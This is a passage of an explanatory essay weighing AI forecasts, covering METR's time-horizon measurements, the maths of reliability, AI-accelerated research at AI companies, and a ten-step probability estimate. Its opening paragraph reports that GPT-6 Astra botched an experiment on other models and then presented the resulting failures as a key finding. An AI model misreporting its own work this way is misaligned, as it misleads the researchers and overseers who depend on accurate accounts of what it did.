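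One of those mistakes is directly relevant to Patel's forecast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, up from 65 per cent for its predecessor a few weeks earlier. If a task has ten independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 65 to 82 per cent raises the chance of meeting all ten from about 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. Real requirements aren't independent, but a score can still stay below the passing mark for a long time and then pass it quickly.

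The result that no model passed any task also needs a correction. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If testers remove tasks once AI can do them, the results will keep showing only the tasks it can't do.

Patel still has a serious argument for expecting AI research to follow mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that although AI systems were starting to automate proof, there was very little evidence that they could ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that they solved a famous problem without those abilities. Mathematicians want understanding as well as settled conjectures, whereas AI companies mostly want models that train more cheaply or answer better, and don't much care why a method works. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its ingredients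 were already known, and a friend of Patel's who works in AI thinks somebody could have combined them two years earlier. A program that runs continuously and can draw on every neighbouring field might find many such combinations.

Mathematicians have been making the first half of this argument. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking, as spectators, what will happen to it. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress still stalls, though he says explicitly that this is not a prediction.

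The second half is less secure, because an idea for training a model is much harder to check than a proof. Testing it requires an experiment, which can be expensive, and an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one. Researchers have to choose which few ideas to test in a large training run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So the mathematics supports Patel on the part of AI research that consists of well-defined problems, but nobody has yet measured how large that part is.

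### Task length and reliability

METR is known for its *time horizon*, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model has an even chance of success, according to the curve. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 40 hours, or that it can do half of an office's weekly work.

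AI's time horizon, the length of task it can finish as measured by how long a person would take, has grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles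 roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. The March estimate of 12 hours had a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66, partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

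An even chance of success is fine for a theorem that Lean will check and poor for a tax return. Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) offers a simple way to convert one into the other. Suppose the model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon's length:

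success rate = 2^(−task length ÷ 50% horizon)

The task length at which the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time is the horizon multiplied by log₂(1 ÷ 0.99), or 0.0145. That length is about 14 minutes for a 16-hour horizon and about 35 minutes for a 40-hour horizon.

The data depart from this, mostly in the wrong direction for anyone who needs reliability. In 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. With a constant failure rate, the second figure should have been 44 minutes. METR's own curve falls less steeply:

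success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

GPT-5's two figures imply a slope, b, of about 0.81. If this year's models have the same slope, which is a guess, their horizons at higher success rates would be much shorter than Ord's model implies.

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, METR's curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
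| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the model can't do some of the short ones. Running the model again can help if the failure was a random slip, but not if the model can't do the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found in the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks that, between about two and 30 minutes, the time a task takes a human hardly affects how difficult it is for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

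Low reliability may be temporary. If the length of task that models can complete with 99 per cent reliability doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 35 minutes to 40 hours in about 22 months, or from nine minutes to 40 hours in about 29 months. Models would then be able to do a week's work almost without fail by some point between autumn 2028 and spring 2029. But progress could slow, as it did for self-driving cars, which improved quickly at first and then much more slowly once the common failures were gone.

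Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the slowdown is already visible in real work. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggested that by September the best models could handle tasks of 26.7 hours with an 80 per cent success rate. Figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI implied tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolations.

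The comparison is a little unfair to METR, since the 26.7 hours comes from converting another index into task lengths. Employees also make vague or impossible requests, which a benchmark leaves out. But users will make such requests too, and other data from OpenAI give a similar result. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 per cent horizon on that work is therefore nearer three hours than 40. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but at 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

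### AI that speeds up AI research

None of the older technologies helped much in developing the next version. A Moon rocket can't be used to design a Mars rocket, and Concorde did nothing to make its successor cheaper. Computer chips are a partial exception, because engineers used computers to design better ones. Chips improved steadily for a long time, but companies had to hire more and more engineers to keep that going.

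Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an outside check that autumn, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

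The estimate is based largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. All of these ratios depend on a point on the index representing the same amount of progress at the top as at the bottom. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property, in which case "twice as fast" has no exact meaning.

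METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Readers can't check the reasoning behind this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version of that report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

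A factor of about two is compatible with very different futures. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If AI does half the work of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. The result is the same if AI does 90 per cent of the work only twice as fast. But in the first case research can never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes, because people or computers still have to do the other half at the old pace. In the second case the limit is ten times as fast. Anyone who expects ten years of progress in one year must believe that less than a tenth of the work will stay at the old pace, or that companies will find ways around the work that does.

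In other scientific fields, testing is already becoming the bottleneck as AI makes ideas easier to produce. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. An AI company can test many ideas without a laboratory, so testing may slow it down less than it slows a biologist, but its experiments still need chips and time.

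OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" on the schedule it had announced a year earlier, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the company's measures of how much its researchers use agents. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A year is a sensible horizon for that judgement, but Patel's forecast for 2030 depends on no such bottleneck appearing for longer than that.

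### What would count against each forecast

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a slower transition than Patel or Legg. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode, Erdil compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as steam engines. Erdil has since shortened these timelines. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

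The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. People and organisations adopt products only as fast as they change their habits, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to exploit because they had to be rebuilt around it.

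| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | At the end of 2028, people still choose the research directions at leading companies, or progress is still only about twice its old pace although AI leads most of the work |
| Legg | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | In January 2028, leading models still fail at ordinary mental tasks that most people can do |
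| Erdil | About 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029; full automation around 2040 | AI beats the best experts in most fields by the end of 2028, or one company speeds up several-fold without more chips |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation over decades | Hospitals, courts and manufacturers hand over most of their work within a few years of AI being able to do it |

One outcome will do little to show which forecaster is more reliable. If two forecasters give the same event 65 and 20 per cent, and it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 2.3 to 1 (0.80 ÷ 0.35). Earlier signs are more useful. If METR's staff still can't use a single evaluation designed by AI at the end of 2027, after perhaps four more doublings of the time horizon, Patel's argument from mathematics will look much weaker. If they are using dozens, Erdil should revise his forecast again.

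Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about adoption is the hardest to test, because laboratory results, even one as spectacular as the Riemann proof, hardly bear on it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's finding about open-ended tasks was no surprise. A fairer test would be how quickly one cautious industry adopts AI, although the first place to look is probably the AI companies, which have strong reasons to adopt it quickly. AI could transform those companies by 2028 while hospitals are still writing procurement rules, in which case Patel and Kapoor would both have some claim to be right.

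### A chain of ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person costs. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
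| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Get the cost below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expand chip and power production | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemic | 90% |
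| Avoid derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. Nobody can score the estimate yet because the deadline is 17 years away, but it depends heavily on the probability given to each step. The first three steps look much more likely after three years of better models and falling prices. Raising each of them to 90 per cent, and changing nothing else, gives about 8 per cent, or 19 times the original figure.

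The steps also share causes. AI that speeds up research should help engineers with robots and chips, and raising the probability of each of those two steps to 80 per cent brings the total to about 18 per cent. The last five steps depend on how long the world has to avoid trouble, such as a war or a depression. Their combined probability is 38 per cent over the 20 years from 2023. If the technical work were finished by 2035, the world would have to avoid trouble for only nine years from 2026. At the same yearly risk, the 38 per cent would rise to 64 per cent, and the total to about 30 per cent.

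These replacement figures are guesses, and a reader who doubts the one for robots can bring the result most of the way back down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each probability conditional and explained it, as critics of long chains usually ask. Even so, revising three of the ten steps after a few years of news could multiply their estimate by 19, which is a good reason not to treat "under 1 per cent" as a confident finding.

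Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list still shows how much their target requires. Patel's forecast for 2030 doesn't depend on robots. AI could match the best experts in every field by then, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could still be right that it won't do nearly all valuable work by 2043, if nobody builds enough cheap machines to lay bricks and look after the elderly.
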